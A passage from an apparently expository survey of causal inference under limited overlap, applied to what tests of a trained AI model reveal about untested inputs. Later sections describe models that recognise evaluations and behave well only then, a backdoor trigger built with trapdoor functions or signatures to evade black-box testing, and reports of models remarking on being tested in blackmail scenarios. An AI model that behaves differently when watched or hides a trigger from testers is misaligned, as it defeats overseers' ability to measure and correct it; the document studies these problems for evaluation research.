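Zero may also be the wrong threshold, and Huang's method lets researchers choose another. Suppose the programme is worth its cost only if it adds at least 100 hours on average. If the missing people gain nothing, the average gain is below 100 hours once they make up more than about half of the population.

A narrow experiment can also score higher on this measure. If σ were half as large and the estimated effect stayed the same, the robustness value for training would rise from 0.37 to 0.54. Recruiting people who all respond alike would therefore make the result look more robust, even though researchers would learn less about everyone else. Huang discusses this paradox in earlier work on generalising from experiments and explains that a more uniform sample captures less of the population's variation.

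### The strength needed to determine a sign

*Fragility in Average Treatment Effect on the Treated under Limited Covariate Support* (Li, 2025) proposes a "minimum assumption strength" for determining whether an effect is positive or negative. Its parameter δ limits how much people's outcomes can affect their chance of appearing in the data. Among people with the same treatment and characteristics, this chance can differ between outcomes by a factor of at most e^δ. Such selection is a different problem from missing overlap, which the paper discusses at length.

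Suppose researchers assign a treatment at random, and 60% of the treated people in the data recover compared with 50% of the untreated. The odds of recovery are 1.5 and 1. Selection could have raised the treated odds by a factor of e^δ and lowered the untreated odds by the same factor, so the true odds could be equal if e^(2δ) = 1.5, or δ ≈ 0.2. The treatment must be beneficial if recovery changes a person's chance of appearing in the data by a factor of less than 1.22.

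Li defines the minimum strength as the smallest δ at which the range of possible effects excludes zero. This definition doesn't work, because the range widens as δ grows. If the range excludes zero at any δ, it also excludes zero at δ = 0, so the smallest such δ is zero, or infinite if no such δ exists. The useful number is the largest δ at which the sign is still certain, which is just under 0.2 in this example.

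The paper's results for LaLonde's job-training data show the confusion, giving the minimum strength as 0, 2.5 and about 1.2 in different places. The 2.5 comes from widening an interval around the estimated effect by multiples of the standard error until it reaches zero. With an estimate of −$932 and a standard error of $388, this takes about 2.4 standard errors, which is just the usual test statistic.

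Li also reports estimates of −$955 and −$909 from restricted samples, and rightly warns that their agreement isn't evidence of robustness, because all three estimates rely on mostly the same people. The randomised experiment behind these data found that training raised earnings by about $900 or $1,800, depending on which participants researchers include. The estimates therefore had the wrong sign and were off by more than four standard errors. A breakdown point of 2.5 standard errors correctly describes how much bias the negative result could withstand, but the actual bias was larger.

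### What covered data reveal about L

If two kinds of tested input are 0.1 apart and have failure rates of 0.02 and 0.06, L must be at least 0.4. Khan and colleagues suggest using the steepest slope of the fitted outcome among covered cases as a lower limit on L. The 5% claim allows slopes of up to 1.5, almost four times as steep as 0.4. This margin is reassuring only if the developer has some reason to think slopes beyond the tested inputs don't exceed 1.5.

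Even the lower limit is hard to estimate. Suppose two kinds of input are only 0.01 apart, both have a true failure rate of 0.02, and testers try each 1,000 times. Chance alone will typically make the observed rates differ by about 0.006, which implies a slope of 0.6. Taking the steepest of many such slopes would greatly exaggerate L. Fitting a smooth model first removes much of this noise, but it can also remove real jumps. Khan and colleagues recommend smooth models partly because they give moderate values of L, so the estimate depends on the analyst's choice of model as well as on the data.

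Koo and colleagues used fitted slopes to choose L = 0.15 for their pesticide study. For each woman, they calculated the slope between her fitted risk and that of every other woman in the same education category, then took the 99th percentile of her slopes. The largest of these percentiles was between 0.13 and 0.15 in each category, though a few fitted slopes may be steeper. The researchers treat 0.15 as a reference point and write that whether a given L is large enough is "generally unverifiable". They repeat the analysis with L at 0.3 and 0.6.

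They also chose L from the data in the simulations where their intervals performed well. But each simulated outcome followed the same formula inside and outside the supported region, so those simulations provide little evidence that the intervals work for outcomes that behave differently where there are no data.

### Why an interval can't adapt to unknown smoothness

Unless the analyst specifies L, a confidence interval can't be both narrow when the outcome is smooth and wide when it is rough. Two possible versions of the tested model show why. The first fails on 2% of all inputs, so θ is 0.020. The second also fails on 2% of tested inputs, but beyond them its failure rate climbs with a slope of 4.9 and reaches 1 on the uncovered inputs, so θ is 0.118.

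Both versions produce test results with exactly the same distribution. If a method's intervals contain the true θ in at least 95% of samples for each version, they must contain 0.020 in at least 95% of samples and 0.118 in at least 95%, whichever version the developer has. At least 90% of the intervals must therefore contain both values and be at least 0.098 wide, even if the model is perfectly smooth. Any method that usually gives a narrower interval because the test results look smooth will miss the true θ too often for the second version, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

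A milder form of the problem occurs even where data exist, because the outcome might have a narrow bump between the observed points. If a bump is half as high but equally steep, it is also half as wide, so half as many observations fall inside it and each gives a weaker signal. With one characteristic, detecting it takes about eight times as much data. A valid interval has to allow for bumps too small to detect, and their possible size depends on the L the analyst assumes. This is why analysts can gain little by estimating L from the same data, as Armstrong and Kolesár found.

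Analysts can avoid the problem by assuming, as Pfister and Bühlmann do, that the outcome is no steeper outside the data than inside. This assumption lets analysts estimate L, but the second version of the model violates it, and the test results can't rule that version out.

### Withholding a region and predicting it

Analysts can test an extrapolation method by hiding the data from one region, predicting it from the rest and comparing the prediction with the hidden data. A failure shows that at least one of the assumed L, the distance measure and the fitted model is wrong, but a success is harder to interpret.

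Suppose the developer has ten kinds of tested input and hides each in turn. Each hidden kind is at distance 0.2 from the nearest remaining tests, where the failure rate is 0.02. The hidden kinds have failure rates between 0.01 and 0.10, so the largest L needed is (0.10 − 0.02)/0.2 = 0.4. If the same limit holds for the uncovered inputs, m is at most 0.10 and θ is at most 0.028.

The developer needs a further assumption to apply this limit to an untested kind of input. One option is to assume that all eleven kinds are exchangeable, as if chance had decided which would go untested. The probability that the untested kind needs a larger L than all the others is then at most 1 in 11. Reducing this bound to 1 in 20 would take 19 hidden kinds instead of ten. Running more tests on each of the ten would measure their failure rates more precisely but wouldn't lower the bound. The calculation also doesn't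 limit how large L could be if the untested kind does need a larger L than the others.

Hiding part of the observed data and predicting it tests extrapolation only to regions that somebody managed to observe. Chance rarely decides which cases go unobserved, so the other regions may be missing for a reason. For example, doctors could hide the results for each age group in turn and predict reactions to penicillin accurately every time, yet learn nothing about patients with a known allergy, who aren't given the drug.

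A withheld-region test is more relevant if analysts create the gap in the way the real one would arise. Khan and colleagues did this with the Yahoo data by imitating a selective rule. However, their four cutoffs define overlapping groups, since users who score between 0.40 and 0.50 also score between 0.25 and 0.50. The four results therefore amount to little more than one test, and they all come from one hour of visits to one website.

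### Benchmarks and expert judgement

Researchers can also judge a breakdown point by comparing it with the bias from omitting a group that the study did observe. Huang calculates the bias that would result from a gap as important as a known subgroup, then divides the bias needed to overturn the conclusion by that amount. A ratio of 3 means that the real gap would have to cause three times as much bias as the benchmark to overturn the conclusion. In the Ugandan data, effects differed most for people under 18 and for those with less than nine years of schooling, so these groups are demanding benchmarks.

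The comparison assumes that the missing people differ from the rest about as much as the chosen subgroup does. Everyone in the Ugandan experiment had applied for a grant and passed the screening, so no subgroup represents people who would never have applied. There is little evidence about how well such benchmarks work, because researchers seldom observe the missing outcomes later.

Experts may know why the missing cases differ, which no one can learn from the covered data, but they are often too confident. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found that physicists had often understated the uncertainty in their measurements of the speed of light and other constants. Physicists could discover their errors by repeating the measurements, but an expert making judgments about a structural gap may never get such feedback.

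Expert judgement is safer when the conclusion can tolerate a large error. In the running example, suppose an engineer accepts the earlier range of 0.02 to 0.06 for m. Even if m were actually five times the upper limit, the model would still fail on no more than 5% of requests. But the engineer's more precise claim, that θ is at most 0.024, would be wrong if m exceeded 0.06 at all.

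## Why overlap and smoothness weaken with many variables

Most of the examples so far describe each case by one or two characteristics, but real records can hold thousands, and an analyst has good reason to use as many as possible. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) gives the example of a nurse's note about a confused patient who refuses to keep an oxygen mask on. That refusal could affect both the patient's treatment and chance of recovery, but it may not appear anywhere else in the hospital's data. Including the notes makes exchangeability more plausible.

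The same details also help predict who gets the treatment. With enough of them, the prediction becomes almost certain for some patients, so their propensity scores approach 0 or 1. D'Amour and colleagues point out that recording more variables therefore makes exchangeability more plausible but overlap less plausible.

### How different the two groups can be

Strict overlap requires π(x) to lie between η and 1 − η for every patient. D'Amour and colleagues prove that this also limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ as a whole.

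Suppose the groups are equal in size and η = 0.1. Let λ(x) be how many times as common patients with characteristics x are among the treated as among the untreated. Then λ(x) = π(x)/(1 − π(x)), which lies between 1/9 and 9. Its mean among the untreated is 1, so given that range, its variance among them is at most (9 − 1)(1 − 1/9) ≈ 7.11. For other values of η, the bound on the variance is 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4.

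Now take any number g calculated from a patient's characteristics. The difference between its means in the two groups equals the covariance of g and λ among the untreated, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. The groups can therefore differ by at most √7.11 ≈ 2.67 standard deviations of g. Applying this to the weighted sum of characteristics that best separates the two sets of means gives the main theorem for equal groups:

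‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ ≤ √(s · (1/(η(1 − η)) − 4)).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ list the mean of each characteristic in the two groups, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The factor s is the largest variance of any weighted sum of the characteristics whose squared weights add up to 1. An analyst can calculate s in each group and use the smaller value.

If the p characteristics are independent and each has a variance of 1, s is 1. The average difference per characteristic is then at most 2.67/√p, which is about 0.27 with 100 characteristics and 0.027 with 10,000. The limit applies to the total, so a few large differences are still possible. For example, seven characteristics could each differ by a full standard deviation if the others did not differ.

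Small differences add up quickly. Suppose the characteristics are independent and normally distributed, and the groups differ by 0.1 standard deviations on each.

| Characteristics | Accuracy of the best possible guess at who was treated | Patients with π between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | practically all |
| 100 | 69% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 99.99997% | fewer than one in a million |

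With normal distributions, strict overlap technically fails whenever the means differ, because extreme values push π towards 0 or 1. With 100 characteristics, few patients have π near 0 or 1, but with 10,000, almost all do.

The theorem is much weaker when the characteristics largely repeat one another. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5 in both groups, s is about p/2, and the average difference can be as large as 1.9 standard deviations no matter how many characteristics there are. Random assignment avoids the problem, because if a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, π is 0.5 however many characteristics the analyst records.

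### Using a classifier to detect failed overlap

The best way to guess whether a patient was treated is to pick whichever is more likely given x. This guess is right with probability π(x) or 1 − π(x), whichever is larger. Under strict overlap neither can exceed 1 − η, so no classifier can be more accurate than that. If a classifier separates treated from untreated patients with 99% accuracy, some propensity scores must be at most 0.01 or at least 0.99.

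Trimming also keeps few patients when a classifier can predict treatment accurately. Among patients with propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9, any classifier errs at least 10% of the time. If a classifier's error rate among all patients is 1%, at most 10% of them can have scores in that range, and trimming to that range removes the rest.

An inaccurate classifier doesn't show that overlap holds. Suppose 5% of patients can never get the drug and a coin toss decides for the others. The best classifier is right only 52.5% of the time, although the violation is structural.

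The analyst must also measure accuracy on new cases, because a classifier that has memorised its training cases can look very accurate on them. The same kind of error can make estimated propensity scores too extreme. In a simulation by Zhang and Cai, treatment depended on one hidden trait, with good overlap, but the analyst saw only a large number of imperfect signs of that trait. Many estimated scores fell below 0.03 or above 0.97, and their share rose with the number of signs. These extreme scores must be estimation errors, because the true score given the signs is an average of the true scores given the trait, and an average can't be more extreme than the numbers that go into it.

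### Why the nearest case is far away

Smoothness bounds rule out little for cases far from the data, and with many variables almost every case is far from the data.

If 100 characteristics each range from 0 to 1, the possible cases fill a cube with sides of length 1 in 100 dimensions. A ball of radius 2 there has a volume of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Balls of that radius around a million observations cover at most 0.03% of the cube, wherever the observations lie, so at least 99.97% of possible cases are more than 2 away from every observation. With L = 0.5, an outcome between 0 and 1 can change by its full range over that distance, so the Lipschitz bounds for these cases are no better than worst-case bounds. If the observations and a new case are random points in the cube, the nearest observation is typically about 2.9 away, and the average distance is 4.1.

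More data barely help, because halving the typical distance to the nearest point takes about 2ᵈ times as many points in d dimensions, or about 10³⁰ times as many when d = 100. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) explains this growth, known as the curse of dimensionality, by cutting each side of a d-dimensional cube in half, which makes 2ᵈ smaller cubes. A smooth function could have a bump in each small cube that points up or down independently of the others, so an analyst with no data from a given small cube can't tell which way its bump points.

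Keeping L at 0.5 while adding variables may be unfair. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* found a much smoother treatment effect in a higher-dimensional dataset than in its simpler simulation, and attributes the difference to the dimension. For example, if the outcome is the average of 100 variables, L is only 0.1. At a distance of 2.9, the outcome can then change by at most 0.29, so the bounds still rule something out. But a smaller L doesn't restore the value of extra data. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (2013) proves that even if L falls in proportion to 1/√d, the number of points needed to guarantee an accurate average over the cube can grow exponentially with d.

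That result concerns guarantees for the worst possible function, without random sampling. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) explains that the typical error of an average over n random points shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension. In the running example, 10,000 random tests therefore measure the failure rate on covered inputs equally well whether a prompt has ten relevant features or ten thousand. Lipschitz bounds need local knowledge of the failure rate, and learning the rate at every individual point is far harder. Krieg and Ullrich report that the curse of dimensionality remains for this task even if the function is infinitely smooth and the analyst samples at random.

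### How overlap shrinks over a sequence of actions

Treatment often involves many decisions in a row. Suppose a new guideline prescribes one action at each step, and doctors in the records chose that action 90% of the time, whatever had happened before. The share of records that follow the guideline throughout is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 after 20 steps and about one in 38,000 after 100. Strict overlap at each step is a weaker condition. With η = 0.1, it allows a particular sequence of 20 actions to have a probability as low as 10⁻²⁰.

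This makes weighting estimators less accurate, because a record's weight is the product of its weights at every step. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the curse of horizon. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error can grow like 2ᴴ, where H is the number of steps, and that the number of records needed by a popular lower-variance version of the estimator can grow just as fast.

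The problem arises even with data that seem sufficient to judge any policy, such as the records of entirely random actions that *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) considers. If a coin toss chose between two actions at each of 20 steps, a million records would contain any particular sequence of actions only about once.

The intuition is right if a patient's current condition captures everything about the past that matters. Suppose there are ten possible conditions. The million records contain 20 million steps but only 20 combinations of condition and action, so the analyst can learn what follows each combination and link the steps together. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* applies the same idea by weighting records according to how often each policy leads to each condition. The method fails if something unrecorded carries over between steps, such as a drug that slowly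 builds up in the body.

The same multiplication applies when a model carries out long tasks. If each of 20 steps independently has a 90% chance of being a kind the tests cover, the tests cover every step in only 12% of tasks. If the model fails on 2% of those tasks, worst-case bounds put its overall failure rate between about 0.2% and 88%.

### What a summary must preserve

A patient's current condition works here because it summarizes a long history. Analysts can look for a similar summary of thousands of characteristics. The information this summary must preserve depends on whether they use it to explain treatment or outcomes. Below, A is again the treatment, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

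For treatment assignment, a summary b(X) must satisfy

X ⊥ A | b(X) and η ≤ P(A = 1 | b(X)) ≤ 1 − η.

The first condition means that, among patients with the same value of b, no other recorded characteristic helps to predict treatment. The propensity score then depends only on b, so strict overlap in b guarantees strict overlap in all the characteristics. If doctors decide by age and severity alone, recording 10,000 other facts does not weaken overlap. But the analyst must assume that none of those other facts is a confounder once age and severity are known, which D'Amour and colleagues warn may not be plausible. Such a summary also cannot create overlap for patients whose propensity score is zero, because it leaves that score unchanged.

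For outcomes, a summary r(X) must satisfy

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ X | r(X) and η ≤ P(A = 1 | r(X)) ≤ 1 − η.

The other characteristics can then predict treatment perfectly, as long as they add no information about how patients would do with or without it. Suppose one clinic gives every patient a drug and another gives it to nobody. If the analyst adjusts for clinic, there is no overlap. But if recovery depends only on treatment and severity, and both clinics see patients of every severity, the analyst can ignore the clinic and compare equally ill patients.

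This second kind of summary can therefore fill a structural gap, but only under an extrapolation assumption, here that the clinic makes no difference. The records provide no test of this assumption, because no two patients got the same treatment at different clinics. If the first clinic also has better nurses, the estimated effect of the drug will include the effect of their care.

Where overlap is poor but not absent, a weaker condition is enough. Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, study the average effect on treated patients. They assume exchangeability given X, and that every kind of treated patient had some chance of going untreated. Let m₀(x) be the mean outcome without treatment. The bias from adjusting for a summary φ(X) instead of X is exactly

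E₀[Cov₀(m₀(X), λ(X) | φ(X))],

where the subscript 0 means that the calculation is among untreated patients. The summary is adequate if this average covariance is zero. In other words, whatever the summary leaves out may predict treatment or outcomes, but the two leftovers must be uncorrelated on average.

For example, suppose all patients have the same φ, but half of the untreated are of a type with a 40% recovery rate and λ = 0.5, and the other half are of a type with a 60% recovery rate and λ = 1.5. The covariance between recovery rate and λ is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so adjusting only for φ would overstate the drug's effect by 5 percentage points. If the two types had the same recovery rate or the same λ, the bias would be zero.

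Clivio and colleagues measure poor overlap by the mean of λ² among the untreated, and prove that replacing the variables with a summary of them never makes overlap worse. Overlap improves most when the summary discards information about treatment, which supports the common advice to leave out variables that predict treatment but not outcomes.

An adequate summary is hard to find. In one of Zhang and Cai's simulations, with 500 people, 1,000 characteristics and poor overlap, replacing all the characteristics with an estimated outcome summary reduced the typical error of a doubly robust estimator from 1.04 to 0.90 when the outcome model was suitable. When the model was unsuitable, the summary raised the error from 4.13 to 4.86. Zhang and Cai offer a partial check based on the fact that, under certain assumptions about noise, an adequate summary leaves the prediction errors for treatment and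 outcome independent of each other. If the errors are dependent, the summary has lost something, but a summary can pass this check and still be inadequate.

### Is there low-dimensional structure to rely on?

Real data seldom fill a 100-dimensional cube. Photographs of one object may contain millions of pixels but differ only in camera angle, distance and lighting. If a million cases lie on a three-dimensional surface of about unit size, a new case on that surface is typically less than 0.01 from the nearest one, and with L = 0.5 the outcome can differ by less than 0.005 between them. *Sample Compression for Real-Valued Learners* (2018) gives a general version of this argument, in which the complexity of Lipschitz functions grows exponentially with the doubling dimension of the data and doesn't depend on the number of recorded characteristics. The doubling dimension is about k if any ball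 can be covered by 2ᵏ balls of half its radius.

The outcome may also be simple even if the data are not. Krieg and Ullrich list several structures that can greatly reduce the number of observations needed. For example, the outcome might be a sum of terms that each involve only a few variables. If each term involves two, 100 variables give only 4,950 pairs to study. The outcome might instead depend on a single weighted sum of all the variables. But Krieg and Ullrich note that the application determines how the outcome depends on the variables, so an analyst can't choose a structure because it is convenient.

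*Geometric Deep Learning* argues that it is unrealistic in most applications, including vision, speech and physics, to assume that a function depends on only a few projections of its input. For example, blurring a photograph reduces it to far fewer numbers and keeps most of its meaning, but loses substantial detail. The book relies instead on known symmetries, such as the fact that a cat is still a cat when it is moved across a picture. This is a good objection to summarizing inputs by a few projections, though a symmetry is also a reason to treat many different inputs as the same.

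When overlap fails, a more serious objection is that an analyst can find low-dimensional structure only in the observed cases. New cases may lie outside that structure, which then does not reduce their distance from the data. The outcome may also depend on a characteristic that did not vary among the observed cases. For example, if no patient with a penicillin allergy gets penicillin, no treated patient has the allergy, and a summary fitted to treated patients' outcomes will leave it out.

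In the running example, suppose the failure rate depends only on how many steps of reasoning a question needs. If the uncovered questions need the same numbers of steps as tested questions that fail at an average rate of 0.03, then m = 0.03 and θ = 0.021. But if every test was in English and the uncovered questions are in Welsh, we can't tell from the tests whether language is safe to ignore. This is true whether we summarize a question by its number of steps or by the network's own internal representation of it.

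## Whether testing a trained model bounds its behaviour on untested inputs

Testers can run a trained model on any input they can write down. A developer who lacks results on Welsh questions, for example, can write some and test the model on them. Doctors don't have this freedom, since they may not give penicillin to allergic patients just to collect missing data. Testers can also run the same input a thousand times, or change a single word and run it again.

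An input stays untested because nobody thought of it, because testers couldn't produce it, or because the budget ran out. Testers can't easily fake years of a company's email, for example, or sign a message with a key they don't have. More thought or money can close many of these gaps, but at any given time the developer has a finite set of results and must decide what they imply about the inputs it hasn't tested.

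### A model that recognises tests

Suppose a model behaves well when it recognises a test and badly otherwise. This looks like hidden confounding, because an unrecorded trait (looking like a test) is related both to which inputs the testers run and to whether the model fails. That description is right if X records only language and topic. But testers can record the complete input, meaning every word of the instructions, conversation, files and tool results that the model receives. The problem then changes:

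1. Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so the probability of each output depends only on the complete input.
2. If X is the complete input, the chance of failure at x is the same whether a tester or a user sends it. Consistency and exchangeability both hold.
3. If the model fails more often in use, it must be receiving different inputs there. Whatever gives the tests away, such as an exam-style question or an implausible tool result, is part of X.
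4. If every test contains such a sign, inputs without one have π(x) = 0, so overlap fails.

Recording which tests contain a sign of testing corrects the estimated failure rate only if some tests lack one. Suppose the model never fails on inputs that contain a sign and fails on 10% of the others, and that real requests never contain one. If 90% of the tests contain a sign, the average failure rate in testing is 1%, but the tests without a sign give the correct rate of 10%. If all the tests contain a sign, recording it only shows which kind of input is missing, and the testers still have to run some inputs of that kind.

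Step 1 requires the tested system to be the one that users get. An input that looks the same could produce a different outcome if the software around the model is different, or if the system has a memory of earlier sessions that the record omits.

If the developer records every detail of each prompt, exact overlap fails almost everywhere, because long prompts almost never repeat. To draw any conclusion about untested prompts, the developer must return to a coarser description and assume that the omitted details, including signs that the model is being tested, don't affect the failure rate.

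### A lower bound for random testing

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an estimate can be when testers see only a model's outputs and draw their inputs at random from a test distribution. Some inputs trigger a different behaviour. They make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs in use. L is the difference in average loss between triggering inputs and others. For any method of estimating the average loss in use from m tests, there is a model for which

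expected error ≥ (δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose that one in a million test inputs and half of all inputs in use trigger the behaviour, and that the model fails on exactly those inputs. Then ε = 0.000001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one triggering input | Lower bound on the expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.124 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.113 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.046 |
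| 3,000,000 | 95% | 0.006 |

The proof compares this model, which has a failure rate of 0.5 in use, with a safe model that never fails. With 100,000 tests, there is a 90% chance that no test input triggers the behaviour, in which case the two models produce identical results. The tester must then give the same estimate for both, and its errors for the two models add up to at least 0.5, an average of at least 0.25. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.90 gives 0.23, so the theorem's figure of 0.11 is about half of what the argument supports.

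Weighting the results to match use doesn't help, because triggering inputs are 500,000 times as common in use as in testing. A single failure in 100,000 tests would produce an estimated failure rate of 500%.

Because ε is positive, this is a practical violation of overlap, and about three million tests would give a 95% chance of at least one failure. If ε were zero, the violation would be structural, and the failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

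### Testers who choose their inputs

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that developers tested on very few snowy roads and then sold to someone who lives in a snowy region. But testers who know about snow can go and drive in it. For testers who choose each input in light of earlier results, Srivastava's bound is much lower:

expected error ≥ (εL/4) · (1 − mε).

With the same ε, L and number of tests, this is about 0.0000002, or 500,000 times smaller. The proof places the trigger at random among all possible inputs to hide it from testers who may try any of them, so on average the trigger is as rare in use as in testing. An error this small matters only if a single failure could be catastrophic.

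For a trigger to be common in use but impossible to find, users' inputs must contain something that testers can't produce. Srivastava constructs such a case with a trapdoor one-way function, which is practically impossible to reverse without a secret. Each input contains two strings, and the model misbehaves if applying the function to the second gives the first. Someone with the secret can make the two strings match in every input the model receives in use. With 128-bit strings, a random guess matches about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

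This proof requires that testers can't compute the function forwards either. Srivastava acknowledges that they could otherwise choose the second string and calculate the first. A digital signature would avoid this weakness, because anyone can check a signature but only the holder of the private key can produce one. Both versions concern a model that somebody deliberately built to evade testing.

Srivastava also gives a more hopeful result for testers who can probe a model's internals to detect when the trigger is active. Suppose the probe catches 90% of triggering inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. To estimate the failure rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 55,000 inputs from the test distribution and as many from deployment.

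The comparison with black-box testing is unfair, because the black-box testers had no deployment inputs. If they could run the model on a random sample of deployment inputs and grade the answers, about 740 inputs would give the same accuracy without a probe. The proof also seems to contain a mistake, because it estimates the loss on triggering inputs as if all 55,000 test inputs contributed, but in this example there is only about a 5% chance that the test sample contains any triggering inputs.

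### When the model may have trained on the test

Even tests that resemble real use can mislead if the model has already seen the answers, and a developer who trains on much of the internet may not be able to rule this out. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks when black-box evaluation is still possible. The evaluator has labelled examples drawn from the distribution of real use and sees the model's answers to them, but the model may have trained on the same examples.

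Talwar proves that accurate evaluation is possible only if a fairly small number of distinct inputs make up most of what users send. The argument again uses two models that answer every example in the sample correctly, but one is right about everything else and the other is wrong. If the sample omits 30% of what users ask, the models' error rates differ by 0.3, so no method can guarantee an estimation error below 0.15.

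Some uses meet the condition. A transit agency's chatbot will often get questions like "How much is a monthly pass?", and memorising the answer to such a question is no disadvantage. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit that Talwar cites, 10,000 distinct words make up nearly 93% of the total and 100,000 make up nearly 99%. A developer could therefore test a text-to-speech system one word at a time, provided its pronunciation of a word doesn't depend on the sentence.

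Conversations are harder to cover with tests. Talwar notes that more than 30% of real ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 kinds of task. That could leave almost 70% outside them, and each kind contains many different prompts. Counting a kind as covered assumes that a model that has memorised some of the prompts in it does equally well on the rest.

Possible contamination also increases the number of examples needed. With k common inputs and a permitted error of α, the number grows like k/α², compared with 1/α² for fresh examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, k = 1,000 and α = 0.05 would require 400,000 examples instead of 400. The extra examples are needed because the model may fail mainly on inputs that happen to be rarer in the sample than in use.

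Extra queries can sometimes expose memorisation. Suppose each input is a string of bits, and its correct label is one if certain unknown positions contain an odd number of ones, and zero otherwise. To check the model's answer on a string x, the evaluator picks a random string r and flips the bits of x wherever r has a one. Under any rule of this kind, the labels of r and the altered string add up to the label of x, counting two ones as zero, so the evaluator can reconstruct the label of x from the model's answers on those two strings. The model is unlikely to have memorised the answer for either one. If it has learned the wrong rule and memorised the test answers, the reconstructed labels will disagree with the true ones about half the time.

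Talwar extends this to other classes of rules with a similar structure. As in PQ learning, the evaluator must assume that the true rule belongs to the class. Correct answers to open-ended prompts rarely satisfy an identity like this one.

### How well models distinguish tests from real use

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models which of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from evaluations. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the best AUROC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models using tools to carry out tasks. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

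Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The measurements depend on the method. Models rated real conversations as more realistic when a Claude model had written the replies, and using the same questions for every model understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. The real transcripts came from public sources, which probably differ from any one company's traffic.

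If a classifier can tell tests from real use, its AUROC sets a minimum on how much the two differ. If the total variation distance between them is v, the classifier's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most v at any cutoff, which limits the AUROC to 1 − (1 − v)²/2. An AUROC of 0.89 therefore requires v to be at least 0.53. A low AUROC is no evidence of good overlap, because the classifier may just be poor.

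Asking a model about a transcript measures what it can recognise, not what it noticed while doing the task. Developers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet Opus 4.5 mentioned being evaluated without prompting in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%.

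Such doubts have already affected what developers publish. Willison (2025) quotes a report in which Anthropic declined to give full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail. The model's responses had often included remarks that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in similar real situations.

Better simulations can make tests harder for models to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, took coding tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code and reran them in a simulated environment. When shown a real and a simulated transcript side by side, the best model tested picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. Scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research still stood out from ordinary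 work.

It is less clear what recognition implies about overlap in those scenarios. The comparison was between sabotage tests and ordinary coding, but the claim of interest is about real opportunities for sabotage. A model might suspect that those are tests too, and Souly and colleagues point out that a test can represent real use if the model is equally suspicious of the same tasks in both. Nobody has a collection of real opportunities to compare with the tests, so it isn't possible to tell from the data whether the two look alike.

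### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can improve overlap by taking their test inputs from actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI takes users' conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a chosen user message and has the new model write the next reply. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it whether each was an evaluation.

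| Source of the transcripts | Share that GPT-5.2 called evaluations |
|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% |
| A public coding benchmark, SWE-Bench | 100% |
| A private question-answering test | 98.89% |

About 95% of real use therefore falls in a region that contains at most about 1% of the transcripts from any of these traditional tests. GPT-5.2 relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

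In the running example, if the developer counts only test-like inputs as covered, the covered share falls from 90% to about 5%. With a failure rate of 0.02 on those inputs, the worst-case interval for the overall failure rate becomes [0.001, 0.947]. The developer can keep the original 90% only by assuming that the model fails equally often whether or not an input looks like a test.

Simulated use does much better, but similar rates in the first two rows don't prove that the distributions match. A more direct check used coding work by OpenAI employees, with another model imitating the tools. When GPT-5.4 was asked which of two continuations was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

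Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with the actual rates after release. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some types are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay as it was for the previous model. The simulation was more useful for rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

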